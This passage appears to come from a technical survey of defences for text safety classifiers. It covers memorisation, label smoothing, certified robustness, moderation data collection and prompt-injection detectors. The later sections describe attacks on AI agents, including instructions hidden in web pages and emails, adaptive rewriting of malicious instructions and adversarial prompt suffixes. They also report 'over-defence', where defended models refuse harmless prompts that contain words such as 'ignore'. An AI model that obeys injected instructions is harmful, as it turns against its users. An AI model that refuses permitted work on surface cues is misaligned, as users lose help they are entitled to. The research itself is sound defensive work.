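If a classifier gets an example right 95% of the time when trained on it and 10% of the time otherwise, the example's memorisation value is 0.85, and the classifier has memorised the label. Measuring this directly requires retraining the model without the example, so *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) used influence functions, which estimate a training example's effect without retraining.

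Feldman models the data as a mixture of many small groups, such as harmful requests that share a topic and a style. In a training set of *n* examples, some groups appear exactly once. If such a group makes up about 1/*n* of all data, similar examples will probably turn up later, and fitting the lone example improves accuracy on them. The group may instead be so rare that it will hardly ever appear again. One example isn't enough to distinguish the two cases, so a classifier that ignores lone examples to avoid learning oddities also loses the useful ones.

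The loss is large when the data have a long tail, meaning that rare groups together make up a substantial share. Feldman considers 50,000 groups and 50,000 training examples, where the *i*-th most common group has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. About 17% of the examples are then the only one from their group. A classifier that fails to fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the best achievable rate, which is about 15% with ten equally common labels.

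This argument is compatible with count smoothing, which shrinks the weight of a word seen once but still uses the evidence, unlike a penalty that sets the weight to zero. Feldman's theory also predicts that limits on memorisation hurt small groups most. He cites privacy-preserving training, which limits how much a model depends on any single example. Accuracy on photographs of house numbers was 82.7% with such training and 92.8% without it.

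Memorisation can also help with inputs outside the memorised group. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that a model can combine rare features it has memorised to handle combinations absent from training.

The case for memorisation is weaker when labels are wrong. If a mislabelled example belongs to a common group, the classifier can learn the correct label from the group's other examples, so memorising the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorisation may reduce accuracy when many labels are wrong, and says it is unclear how far the theory applies to typical datasets. The theory also concerns average error, which is a poor measure of robustness when an attacker can search for a harmful text that the classifier has memorised as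 harmless.

### Testing whether a word's link to a label exceeds chance

A neural classifier can also learn associations between single words and labels that arise by chance or from how the data was collected. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill et al., 2021) proposes a test for such associations. It defines a competency problem as a task in which no single word should carry any information about the label, so any link between one word and a label is an artifact of the data. For example, "amazing" is common in favourable film reviews, but a competent reader would not judge a review by that word alone, because it may follow "not" or be sarcastic.

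To test a word, let *n* be its number of occurrences, *p* the share of them that carry a given label, and *p*₀ the share one would expect if the word were uninformative. The test statistic is

*z* = (*p* − *p*₀) / √(*p*₀ × (1 − *p*₀) / *n*)

It measures how far the observed share is from the expected share, in units of the variation expected by chance. The table shows its values for invented words in a dataset where half the examples are harmful, so *p*₀ = 0.5.

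| Occurrences in harmful texts | Harmful share | *z* |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 100% | 1.7 |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 2.0 |
| 25 of 25 | 100% | 5.0 |
| 5,300 of 10,000 | 53% | 6.0 |

When a tester checks thousands of words, some will score highly by luck. A Bonferroni correction allows for this by dividing the accepted chance of a false alarm by the number of words. With the 28,000 words in Gardner and colleagues' main example and an overall false-alarm chance of 1%, *z* must exceed about 5. The word in the first row fails this test even though it appeared only in harmful texts, while the word in the last row passes with a harmful share of just 53%.

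Their main example was SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Many words exceeded the threshold, and "for", "to" and "there" were among the highest-scoring. To see whether these links between words and labels affect a trained model, Gardner and colleagues gave it single words as input. For each label, they compared the 50 highest-*z* words with the 50 lowest. The model's average probability for the label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for the high-*z* words. In a second dataset, about a hundredth of the size, the gap was 2 points. Single-word inputs are unnatural, so the model may use these words differently in full sentences.

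Collecting more data in the same way does not remove the links between words and labels. Suppose someone assembling a balanced dataset discards a fraction *r* of the harmless texts that contain a certain word and draws replacements. The harmful share among texts with that word becomes 1 / (2 − *r*), which is 56% for *r* = 0.2, however large the dataset grows. More data only makes the bias easier to detect, with *z* rising from 1.1 at 100 occurrences of the word to 11 at 10,000.

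Editing can remove suspicious links between words and labels. An editor changes a few words in a text, and an annotator labels the result again. According to Gardner and colleagues' analysis, such edits should reverse the label about half of the time. If every edit reverses it, the words left in place become associated with the opposite label instead of losing their association. In a set of yes-or-no questions, where the typical word's edits reversed the label 43% of the time, nearly all links in the edited texts were within the range expected by chance. In a set of film reviews, where every edit reversed the label, the edited texts had about as many suspicious links as the originals.

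The choice of *p*₀ needs care in safety data because harmful texts are usually a minority. *CKBP v2* (2023), which applied the test to a dataset of commonsense statements, set *p*₀ to the label's share of the data and left out words with fewer than 20 occurrences. The cutoff is important because the *z* formula relies on an approximation that holds only for large *n*. If 10% of texts are harmful, a word with three occurrences, all harmful, gets a *z* of 5.2 and passes. But the exact probability of that result by chance is 0.1³, or 1 in 1,000, so about 28 of every 28,000 words with three occurrences would pass by chance. An exact binomial calculation is safer for rare words.

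A link with a high *z* can still be useful. The name of a nerve agent may really be more common in harmful prompts than in harmless ones, and Gardner and colleagues accept that such links help for classifying only the texts people ordinarily write. The links become a weakness when someone can choose other words.

### Label smoothing

Neural classifiers usually train towards a target of 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. Label smoothing moves a fraction *α* of the target away from the correct label and spreads it evenly over all *K* labels:

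smoothed target = (1 − *α*) × original target + *α* / *K*

With two labels and *α* = 0.1, the targets are 0.95 and 0.05. For a harmful example that the classifier gives a probability *p* of harm, the training error is then

−0.95 × ln *p* − 0.05 × ln(1 − *p*)

This error is smallest at *p* = 0.95, a log-odds of ln(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9. With a target of 1, the error is −ln *p*, which keeps falling as the log-odds rises, so training keeps pushing the log-odds up. With the smoothed target, training does not push the log-odds above about 2.9, although a new text can still have a higher one.

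Label smoothing caps the ideal log-odds at the same value however much evidence there is. The ideal is 2.9 both for a text full of phrases that occurred thousands of times in training and for a text whose only telling phrase occurred once. Count smoothing treats these cases differently, so label smoothing cannot replace it as a remedy for scarce data.

Yang, Roth and colleagues (2022), in *In and Out-of-Domain Text Adversarial Robustness via Label Smoothing*, tested whether label smoothing makes classifiers harder to fool. They fine-tuned BERT with and without it, mostly with *α* = 0.45, and attacked up to 1,000 test texts per dataset. The three main attacks replace words while trying to preserve the meaning. TextFooler and BAE need only the model's outputs, while SemAttack also uses the model's gradients, which show how a small change in the input would move the score. The attack success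 rate is the share of correctly classified texts that the attack causes the model to misclassify.

| Training data → test data | TextFooler | BAE | SemAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) → same | 96% → 89% | 57% → 53% | 86% → 54% |
| News topics (AG News) → same | 88% → 77% | 75% → 63% | 53% → 30% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) → same | 99% → 93% | 55% → 45% | 94% → 36% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) → same | 97% → 96% | 75% → 75% | 99% → 92% |
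| SST-2 → Yelp | 100% → 98% | 64% → 61% | 96% → 68% |
| SNLI → other sentence pairs (MNLI) | 95% → 93% | 83% → 81% | 100% → 99% |

Each cell gives the attack's success rate without and with label smoothing. Within the training domain, accuracy on unaltered text changed by less than half a percentage point. Outside that domain, the gains in robustness were mostly smaller, and accuracy on MNLI fell from 73.4% to 72.1%. With *α* = 0.1, TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 fell only from 96% to 94%, but on AG News it fell to 78%, nearly as far as with *α* = 0.45.

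Label smoothing did not always help. In Yang and colleagues' tests on ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, the success rate of the BAE attack on SST-2 rose from 60% to 65% with label smoothing. The success rates also combine errors in both directions, so they do not show how smoothing would affect a content-safety classifier's misses and false positives separately.

Label smoothing also affects the choice of threshold. With two labels and *α* = 0.45, the target probability for a harmful training example is 0.775, so an operator who kept a threshold of 0.9 from an unsmoothed classifier might flag almost nothing.

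### Real robustness or only lower confidence

Attack programs find weak points by changing a text and checking whether the classifier's score moves. A defence can make an attack fail by hiding these movements, even if the texts that would fool the classifier still exist. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* with temperature scaling, which divides all of a classifier's raw scores by one constant. This changes the stated confidence but never which label scores highest, so the classifier's verdicts stay the same.

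They used the scaling to push a film-review classifier's confidence close to 100%. Its accuracy under an attack that misspells words appeared to rise from 20% to 66%. They then rescaled the scores to a normal range, searched for altered texts again, and gave those texts to the overconfident classifier, whose accuracy fell to 22%. An extremely underconfident version, with probabilities barely above 50%, reached 32% under the same attack, and a similar search reduced that to 22%.

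Yang and colleagues' results partly fit this explanation. The reductions were usually largest for SemAttack, which relies on gradients. Yang and colleagues did not rescale the smoothed models before attacking them, so some of the reduction may come from a less informative score. But label smoothing lowers confidence much less than Raina and colleagues lowered it. On SST-2, BERT's average confidence on the texts with which TextFooler fooled it was 64% with label smoothing and 78% without. Label smoothing also changes the weights, so it can change verdicts, which temperature scaling alone cannot do.

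Raina and colleagues also found a training method that still improved robustness after rescaling. They divided the raw scores by 200 during training, so fitting the examples required larger gaps between the scores for different labels. After rescaling, accuracy under the misspelling attack was 35% with the method and 21% without it. Accuracy also rose under three word-replacement attacks, while accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by one point, to 87.6%. This shows that changing the training objective can produce real robustness. However, label smoothing brings the scores closer together, so the result does not show whether it has the same effect. Repeating Yang and colleagues' attacks on rescaled models would distinguish between the two explanations.

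### Randomised smoothing and its certificate

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a classifier's verdict, so it doesn't depend on how well a particular attack program searches. Randomised smoothing provides a certificate by classifying many damaged copies of a text. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) developed RanMASK, a version of this method for text, in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*.

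Suppose a message has 20 words. The program picks four positions at random, blanks out the other 16 words and classifies what is left. It repeats this many times and takes the majority label. The classifier is trained on texts with blanks so it can handle such fragments.

Suppose an attacker replaces two of the 20 words. Of the 4,845 ways to choose four positions out of 20, 3,060 (63%) avoid both altered words. In those cases the copy is the same as it was for the original message, so it gets the same verdict. The attacker can influence only the remaining 37% of the votes. If more than 87% of the copies of the original message get a harmful verdict, more than 50% still do after the attack, whichever two words the attacker replaces and whatever the new words are.

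In general, for a text of *N* words with *k* of them kept, a verdict withstands any *d* replacements if its share of the votes exceeds

1/2 + 1 − C(*N* − *d*, *k*) / C(*N*, *k*)

where C(*N*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* positions out of *N*. The table gives the required share for a 20-word message.

| Words replaced | Share of votes needed, 4 words kept | Share of votes needed, 2 words kept |
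|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 60% |
| 2 | 87% | 69% |
| 3 | impossible | 78% |
| 5 | impossible | 95% |

For longer texts the program cannot try every combination, so it estimates the share from a sample. If the classifier labels 900 of 1,000 random copies harmful, the true share is above 87% with about 99% confidence. This requires running the classifier 1,000 times for one message, which would take a lot of computation with a large guard model.

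An operator sees only the message that arrives, not the original. The same calculation still helps, because if more than 87% of that message's copies get a harmless verdict, no message within two replacements of it would have got a harmful one. The certificate guarantees only that the verdicts are consistent. If the classifier would have passed the original harmful message, that wrong verdict can be certified too.

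The masking that limits an attacker also hides real evidence. If one rare word is the only sign of harm, it is masked in 80% of the copies, so the majority vote lets the message through. In a 20-word message where any one of several words is enough to reveal the harm, three such words expose it in 51% of the copies, a bare majority. A certificate against two replacements requires eight such words. Harm that depends on one unusual name or code word is the hardest kind to detect with this method.

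The method works better on news topics than on sentiment, because almost any few words from a sports report reveal its subject. Zeng and colleagues certified more than half of the texts in AG News against any five word replacements. In SST-2, where reviews are shorter and a single word can decide the sentiment, they certified more than half against only two. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that masking more words on AG News strengthened RanMASK's certificates but lowered its accuracy. With 40% of words masked, accuracy was 96.2% and the median certificate covered one word. With 90% masked, accuracy was 91.1% and the median certificate covered five. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), which proposes a rival defence, reports about 90% accuracy with 90% masked and 93% with 30% masked.

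RanMASK's certificate covers only replacements. Inserting a word shifts every later position, so the masked copies no longer match those of the original text. *CERT-ED* (2024) deletes words at random instead of masking them, which allows certificates against insertions, deletions and replacements together. It gave larger certificates and better accuracy than RanMASK on four of five datasets, and was more robust in 38 of 50 tests with actual attacks, though results were more mixed for attacks that insert or delete text. An earlier method, *Text-CRS* (2023), certifies each type of change separately. *CERT-ED* calculates that Text-CRS gives no guarantee against combinations of these changes for texts longer than two words.

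*RobustMask* (2025) applies masking to systems that rank documents, where an attacker alters a document to change its rank. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) masks each token independently with a fixed probability and adapts the certificates to that scheme.

None of these guarantees covers a full paraphrase. Someone who rewrites a 20-word request may change 15 of its words, far more than a limit of two or five allows. Certificates are therefore most useful where an attacker can make only small changes, or must keep the harmful request intact and add text to it.

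### Erase-and-check for prompts

Erase-and-check, a method from 2023, protects a prompt filter against attackers who leave a harmful request intact and add text to it, such as a string of odd tokens at the end. The method deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit, and runs the filter on the original prompt and every shortened copy. It blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

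If the attacker adds no more tokens than the limit, one of the shortened copies is the original harmful request. If the filter flags that request on its own, the program is therefore guaranteed to block the longer prompt too, whatever the added tokens are. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* notes that certificates based on deleting tokens can cover very long suffixes, and that their certified accuracy depends closely on the detector's accuracy on the original text. Erase-and-check thus preserves the filter's recall against this attack but doesn't improve it. The guarantee does not apply if the attacker also rewords the request so that the filter misses it.

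Requiring only one flag makes false positives more likely. If the filter checks 20 copies and wrongly flags each with a probability of 0.1%, the false positive rate for the whole prompt can reach 2%. The rate would be lower if several false flags fell on the same prompt, which may happen because the copies overlap heavily. Shortening can also make a harmless prompt look alarming. For example, "How do I kill a frozen process on my laptop?" could be cut to "How do I kill a".

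In the earlier example with 170 harmful prompts per million, raising the false positive rate from 0.1% to 2% would cut precision from 13% to about 0.8%.

Attackers can also put the added text in the middle of a prompt, and guarding against that requires checking many more copies. In a 100-token prompt, there are 1,810 ways to delete one unbroken stretch of up to 20 tokens. If the attacker can scatter 20 tokens anywhere, there are too many possible deletions to check. Random deletion avoids checking them all, but taking a majority vote over random copies brings back the problem that deletion can remove a decisive word.

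### Defences aimed at misspelled and rare words

Masking and deletion treat all words alike, but many attacks introduce words that are rare or absent in the training data. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi et al., 2019) places a word-recognition model in front of the classifier. The model uses context to predict the word the writer meant and passes that word to the classifier. When it cannot recognise a word, the classifier receives a fallback, such as the original spelling, a neutral word or the prediction of a second recogniser with a larger vocabulary.

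In the earlier spam example, a recogniser that reads "che@p" as "cheap" would restore the 2.09 that the respelling removed from the message's log-odds, even if no one had labelled messages with the new spelling. The neutral fallback works like a neutral prior for unseen words.

A word recogniser can also introduce errors by misreading genuine rare words. Chea is a Cambodian surname, and a recogniser that reads it as "cheap" would add 2.09 to the spam score of a legitimate message. Passing unknown words through unchanged avoids that error but lets deliberate misspellings reach the classifier, so the choice of fallback affects both the false positive rate and the miss rate.

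Mozes and colleagues (2021) use word frequency to detect attacks that replace words with synonyms. These attacks often substitute words rarer than the originals, since a common synonym is more likely to leave the classification unchanged. The detector replaces rare words with more frequent words of similar meaning and classifies the text again. If confidence in the originally predicted class falls by more than a set amount, the detector flags the text as a probable attack.

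The detector looks for a rare word that has a large effect on the verdict, so a text with an unusual but irrelevant surname would pass. But a technical term that determines the verdict would cause a false alarm if the detector replaced it with a vaguer word. An attacker can avoid detection by using only common synonyms, though that leaves fewer words to choose from.

### Adversarial training against rewritten text

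Adversarial training adds altered examples with their correct labels to the training data, as retraining did for spam filters. Its benefits may be mostly limited to the kind of attack used in training. When Raina and colleagues trained a film-review classifier on misspelled reviews, accuracy under the same misspelling attack rose from 20% to 37%. Under three word-replacement attacks not used in training, it rose by only 3 to 6 percentage points. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89% to 87%.

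Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, apply adversarial training to a newer problem, indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the web pages, emails and files that an AI agent reads while working for a user. Their detector scores each sentence and deletes those it classifies as malicious before the agent reads the document. This problem differs somewhat from content-safety classification, because an instruction to send money may be harmless in one task and malicious in another, but in both, the classifier must handle wording that an attacker chooses.

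The detector uses two vectors for each sentence. One represents the sentence alone. The other is the difference between the vector for the user's request plus the whole document and the vector for the same text without the sentence. A small neural network turns the two into a probability. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of long agent tasks, a version that ignored the surrounding sentences deleted too much harmless text. With that version, the agent completed 17% of tasks when no attack was present, compared with 37% with the full detector.

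Liu and colleagues then trained the detector further on altered examples:

training error = *ρ* × error on altered examples + (1 − *ρ*) × error on original examples

The altered examples came from two methods. One shifts the vectors of malicious sentences in whichever direction most increases the detector's error, even if no real sentence has the resulting vector. The other uses a language model to paraphrase the malicious instructions in seven styles. The two methods gave similar results, though paraphrasing usually preserved slightly more of the agent's usefulness.

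In the tests, another language model acted as an adaptive attacker and rewrote each malicious instruction over six rounds, using feedback from the defended agent. The table shows the results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. AgentDojo is an older benchmark with shorter tasks.

| Defence | AgentDojo: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDojo: adaptive attacks that succeed | AgentDyn: tasks completed, no attack | AgentDyn: adaptive attacks that succeed |
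|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 52.5% | 46.7% | 35.1% |
| Detector, no adversarial training | 57.6% | 8.0% | 36.7% | 8.6% |
| Paraphrases, *ρ* = 0.005 | 57.1% | 6.6% | 26.7% | 8.3% |
| Paraphrases, *ρ* = 0.01 | 50.5% | 3.8% | 26.1% | 6.5% |
| Paraphrases, *ρ* = 0.05 | 41.7% | 0.0% | 3.3% | 1.6% |

Most of the protection comes from the detector itself. On AgentDojo, adversarial training reduced successful attacks to zero, but the agent completed 16 percentage points fewer tasks than with the ordinary detector. On AgentDyn, the agent could do almost nothing under the strongest setting shown. The figures with adversarial training are averages over three training runs, so small differences from the ordinary detector may be due to chance. The best setting also varied by task. In banking tasks, training on altered examples reduced successful attacks with almost no loss of usefulness, while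 in GitHub tasks it improved security only a little and made the agent much less useful.

On AgentDojo, Liu and colleagues' detector and a competing filter, PIGuard, both stopped every attack from a fixed set. When the attacker could adapt, 8% of attacks got past Liu and colleagues' detector and 27% got past PIGuard, so testing with fixed attacks alone would have missed much of the difference between them. The adaptive attacker used only six rounds of automated rewriting, and one with more time might succeed more often.

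## Rare harms and overfitted phrases in moderation systems (from 2018)

A toxicity classifier can learn to treat a harmless word as toxic if the word appears mostly as an insult in its training data. Jigsaw, a Google unit, trained a classifier on comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017, presented at a conference in 2018), Dixon, Li and colleagues traced the fault to the makeup of the training data.

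The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but 0.5% of all comments. If the training data had the same share of toxic comments as the test sample, about 9.6%, then roughly 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic. About 640 of the 127,820 training comments contained the word, so the skew was not caused by a shortage of examples, and count smoothing would make little difference. Other terms were both skewed and rare. "Queer" appeared in fewer than 80 comments, about half of them toxic by the same calculation.

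Dixon and colleagues corrected the balance by adding harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained each skewed term, until the toxic share of text with that term matched that of the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments, because toxic comments tend to be short and the classifier was sensitive to length. They added 4,620 passages, less than 4% of the training data. They didn't have to label them all, because 99.5% of the 1,000 they checked were harmless.

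To measure the bias, they put identity terms into template sentences, half of them toxic, and compared each term's false positive rate with the overall rate:

false positive equality difference = Σ |overall false positive rate − false positive rate for the term|

Adding the targeted passages lowered the sum from 74.1 to 52.9. Adding the same number of random Wikipedia passages instead raised it slightly, to 77.7, so the improvement did not come from extra data alone. On ordinary comments, the chance that a toxic comment outscored a harmless one stayed at 96%. Rates still differed between terms after the correction, and the method works only for terms that someone has thought to list.

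### Finding harms that occur once in thousands of texts

OpenAI's 2022 moderation classifier had to recognise harms for which there was little data. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled prompts and hateful threats in 0.017%. An annotator would have to read about 2,500 random prompts to find one case of self-harm, and about 5,900 to find one hateful threat.

They therefore used active learning, in which the current classifier helps choose the texts that annotators label next. Each round has four steps.

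1. The team draws a large random batch of real traffic, masks personal information and scores every text with the current classifier.
2. It selects texts in three ways. Some are random, so that part of the data stays typical of real traffic. Others are a random pick from the texts that score above a threshold for some category of harm. The rest are those with scores closest to 0.5, where the classifier is least certain.
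3. It pools the selections and rebalances them using metadata. The weight of a group of texts grows with the square root of its size, so a group 100 times as large as another gets only ten times the weight.
4. Annotators label the result, and the team adds it to the training data and trains a new classifier.

Markov and colleagues compared this loop with purely random selection. Both began with 6,000 labelled public texts and ran for three rounds. In each round, they scored 500,000 texts and selected about 2,000 for labelling.

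| Category | Share of randomly selected texts | Share of texts selected by active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 21 |
| Graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17 |
| Any harm | 3.4% | about 40% | 12 |

The highest ratio, 22, is imprecise because random sampling found only about two hateful threats in 6,000 texts (0.03% of three rounds of 2,000), compared with about 40 for active learning. But the ratio was at least 10 in all eight categories, and in each one, classifiers trained on the actively selected texts improved more than those trained on random texts.

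Two of the active learning loop's three selection methods rely on the current classifier's scores, so they miss harmful texts that the classifier confidently rates as harmless. Such texts can enter the training data only through the random selection, where rare harms almost never appear. Active learning therefore works best for harms that the classifier already partly recognises, and less well for wording that someone has chosen because it scores low.

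The first classifier had almost no training data for some categories, so the team had GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI language model, write examples from templates filled with randomly chosen details. A template for self-harm specified the narrator, the type of text and an unrelated word to include, such as "camera". It also included an instruction not to use the phrase "self-harm", so that the classifier would not rely on that phrase alone.

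Wrong labels are especially damaging in rare categories because there are few correct labels to outweigh them. To find them, Markov and colleagues periodically split the training data in two, trained a classifier on each half and used it to score the other half, because a neural classifier may memorise wrong labels it was trained on. They audited a sample of the texts where the label and the classifier disagreed, and if more than 30% of the sample had wrong labels, annotators relabelled all the disputed texts.

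### Deleting tokens to find what a score depends on

A classifier can label a training text correctly for the wrong reason. To check for this, Markov and colleagues removed tokens from training texts one by one until the score fell below 0.8. The tokens left just before that point were enough for a confident classification.

On average, this reduced a text from 722 characters to 16. The team compared the remaining fragments with other companies' classifiers and with keyword lists, and inferred that about 97% were unsafe. They reviewed the other 3% by hand and found three faults. Punctuation such as a full stop sometimes raised the score. Some fragments were long and close to the original text, which suggested that the classifier had memorised it. Others were pieces of words spelled with spaces between the letters, so the classifier had reacted to a meaningless remnant instead of the word.

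The 97% figure shows that the classifier usually responds to alarming words, but not that it distinguishes between the ways a text can use them, because a slur is an unsafe fragment whether the writer is attacking someone or reporting abuse. The comparison could also miss biases that the other classifiers share. Because the team ran the probe on training texts, it could not test how the classifier treats words absent from them.

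People testing the classifier by hand found further faults. Texts containing "#" got high hate scores, probably because many of the hateful training examples came from academic collections of short tweets. The training data included plenty of texts with "#", but they came from an unrepresentative source. The word "black" raised scores for hate and violence even in a sentence about cats.

### "All immigrants", hateful in 17 of 21 texts

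Early versions of the classifier could also rate the bare phrase "all immigrants" as hate. Of the 21 training texts that contained the phrase, 17 were hateful. One of the four harmless texts warned that threatening to kill all immigrants leads to jail. The texts came from a public test suite for hate-speech detectors, so the proportion reflects the suite writers' choice of sentences and is weak evidence of how people use the phrase.

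Count smoothing hardly changes this estimate. The raw share is 17/21, or 0.81. Robinson's formula from the spam filters, with its usual starting values, gives (0.5 + 17) / 22, or 0.80. A prior based on real traffic has more effect. If the assumed share is 0.17%, the rate of hate in OpenAI's random sample, and the prior counts as ten examples, the estimate is

(10 × 0.0017 + 17) / (10 + 21) = 0.55

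That is still more than 300 times the base rate. A stronger prior would lower the estimate further, but would also lower it for phrases that really are hateful. The table compares "all immigrants" with an invented threat that appears in 17 texts, all hateful.

| Method | "All immigrants" (17 of 21) | Real threat (17 of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| No prior | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Robinson's starting values | 0.80 | 0.97 |
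| Base-rate prior worth 10 examples | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Base-rate prior worth 150 examples | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| No prior, 150 new harmless texts with "all immigrants" | 0.10 | 1.00 |

A prior strong enough to correct the error also makes the system miss the real threat, because the formula uses only the counts, which are nearly the same for the two phrases. Adding harmless texts that contain "all immigrants" lowers the estimate for that phrase alone, because these texts supply evidence that the original sample lacked. A neural classifier doesn't store such shares, but it learns from the same 21 texts, so it needs the same additional evidence.

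A statistical screen of the training data might not have caught this phrase either. In a dataset with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, Gardner and colleagues' test gives 17 of 21 a *z* of 2.8, well below the threshold of about 5 they used when checking thousands of words. Probing the trained classifier can find such phrases because it measures their effect on the score directly.

### Contrasting examples and noisy ones

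OpenAI's team used templates to supply contrasting examples. A template such as "[subject] is selfish" produced a hateful example when the subject was a group of people and a harmless one when it was an object such as a black blanket. This was meant to teach the classifier that neither the insult nor a word like "black" is hateful by itself. Context matters for other kinds of harm too. As Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*, "pot" can mean marijuana or a container, so a ban on the word would catch both.

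The next table shows the effect on real traffic, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises a classifier's precision across all levels of recall. A perfect classifier has an AUPRC of 1, and a random one has an AUPRC of about the base rate.

| Training data | Hate | Self-harm | Graphic violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 90,000 public texts | 0.417 | 0.063 | 0.165 |
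| The same, plus 69,000 curated synthetic texts | 0.551 | 0.086 | 0.093 |
| The same, plus 60,000 labelled texts from real traffic | 0.843 | 0.621 | 0.443 |

The synthetic texts helped most with hate, the category the templates targeted, but the score for graphic violence fell. Adding a smaller set of labelled texts from real traffic then improved all three categories much more.

The templates also made naming a group a perfect predictor of the label within the synthetic texts. As Markov and colleagues describe them, every synthetic text about a group of people is hateful and every one about an object is harmless. Gardner and colleagues found a similar problem when every edit to a text reversed its label. In Markov and colleagues' work, harmless sentences about people had to come from other data, and the finished classifier could still give higher hate scores to texts containing "gay" and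 higher sexual-content scores to texts containing "her".

Adding more synthetic text, unchecked, made the classifier worse. Markov and colleagues generated twice as many examples as the labelled training set held, and labelled each one as harmful or not by what the prompt had asked for, regardless of what the language model wrote. Earlier studies had reported gains from such data, but mostly where there were few or no labelled examples. The team suspects that the wrong labels did more harm in their case because they already had a large, carefully labelled dataset.

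They also tried to correct for unrepresentative public data without labelling more traffic. A second network was trained to distinguish the classifier's internal representations of public texts from those of 100,000 unlabelled production texts, while the classifier learned representations that made this difficult. With only public labels, this method raised AUPRC for self-harm from 0.063 to 0.281 and for hate from 0.417 to 0.491. Once the training data included 60,000 labelled production texts, the method added little for self-harm and slightly lowered AUPRC for hate, from 0.843 to 0.818.

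### Trigger words in prompt-attack detectors

Prompt-injection detectors, which look for text that tries to override an AI system's instructions, have a problem much like the one with identity terms. Attacks often contain words such as "ignore", so a detector may learn to flag the word itself. Li and Liu (2024) call this over-defence in *InjecGuard*. ProtectAIv2, a widely used detector, flagged a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning in some code.

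The NotInject benchmark tests whether classifiers mistake harmless prompts for attacks when the prompts contain words common in attacks. Its developers ranked words by frequency in attacks and in harmless prompts, and picked those that ranked much higher in attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise narrowed the list to 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless prompts, a third with one trigger word, a third with two and a third with three, and people checked that none contained an attack.

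| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 99% | 73% | 3% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 43% | 14% | 51% |
| LakeraGuard | 12% | 9% | 47% |
| LlamaGuard3 | 0.3% | 5% | 72% |
| GPT-4o, asked to detect attacks | 13% | 9% | 21% |
| InjecGuard | 13% | 14% | 23% |

A low false positive rate on NotInject does not by itself show that a detector uses context. LlamaGuard3, a general guard model, flagged only one of the 339 prompts but missed most attacks. PromptGuard flagged so many ordinary prompts that trigger words cannot be the only cause of its false positives.

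Li and Liu's work on their detector, InjecGuard, shows that adding training examples of rare attacks can create new false positives. Attacks hidden in formats such as CSV files were rare in the training data, so they added examples in 17 formats. The detector then caught 76% of attacks, up from 70%, but it also wrongly flagged 36% of NotInject prompts, up from 25%.

To bring that rate down, Li and Liu scored every token in the detector's vocabulary by itself. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the detector flags has too much weight. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 1,000 harmless texts containing combinations of these tokens, and they retrained the detector from scratch with these texts included. The retrained detector flagged 13% of NotInject prompts and missed slightly fewer attacks than before. Continuing to train the existing detector on the new texts instead left the rate at 32%.

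They also tried a published method that makes a model rely less on shortcuts without adding new examples. It lowered the rate on NotInject just as far, but missed attacks rose from 24% to 34%. This resembles the strong prior in the "all immigrants" example, which weakened good evidence along with bad. Still, NotInject may overstate InjecGuard's performance, because the same language model wrote both the corrective texts and the test prompts by working one to three suspicious words into a harmless sentence.

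### Over-defence in 2026

Two studies from early 2026 found the same weakness in language models that developers had fine-tuned to resist injected instructions, rather than in separate detectors. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) inserted either a trigger word or an unrelated technical term of similar length into harmless prompts. A single trigger word raised false refusals by up to 50%, while the technical terms had no such effect. When a prompt contained two harmless exam questions, a version of Llama 3 trained with a defence called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second, while the original model refused 4% of the second. Injected instructions usually come late in a prompt, and the defended model had apparently learned to refuse whatever appears there.

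*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports that a model trained with StruQ refused about 70% of harmless texts containing trigger words, including documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. With SecAlign, a rival method, the refusal rate was 3% to 7% for general texts but 45% to 65% when the text also concerned security. These rates are rough because the test had only 61 texts. The contrast suggests that SecAlign's training linked refusal to a combination of words instead of a single word.

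General guard models do better on NotInject, though some wrongly flag more prompts as the number of trigger words rises. According to *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), IBM's Granite guard flagged 1.8% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. For Qwen3Guard, the rate rose from zero to 3.5%, or only four of 113 prompts. LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, flagged none.

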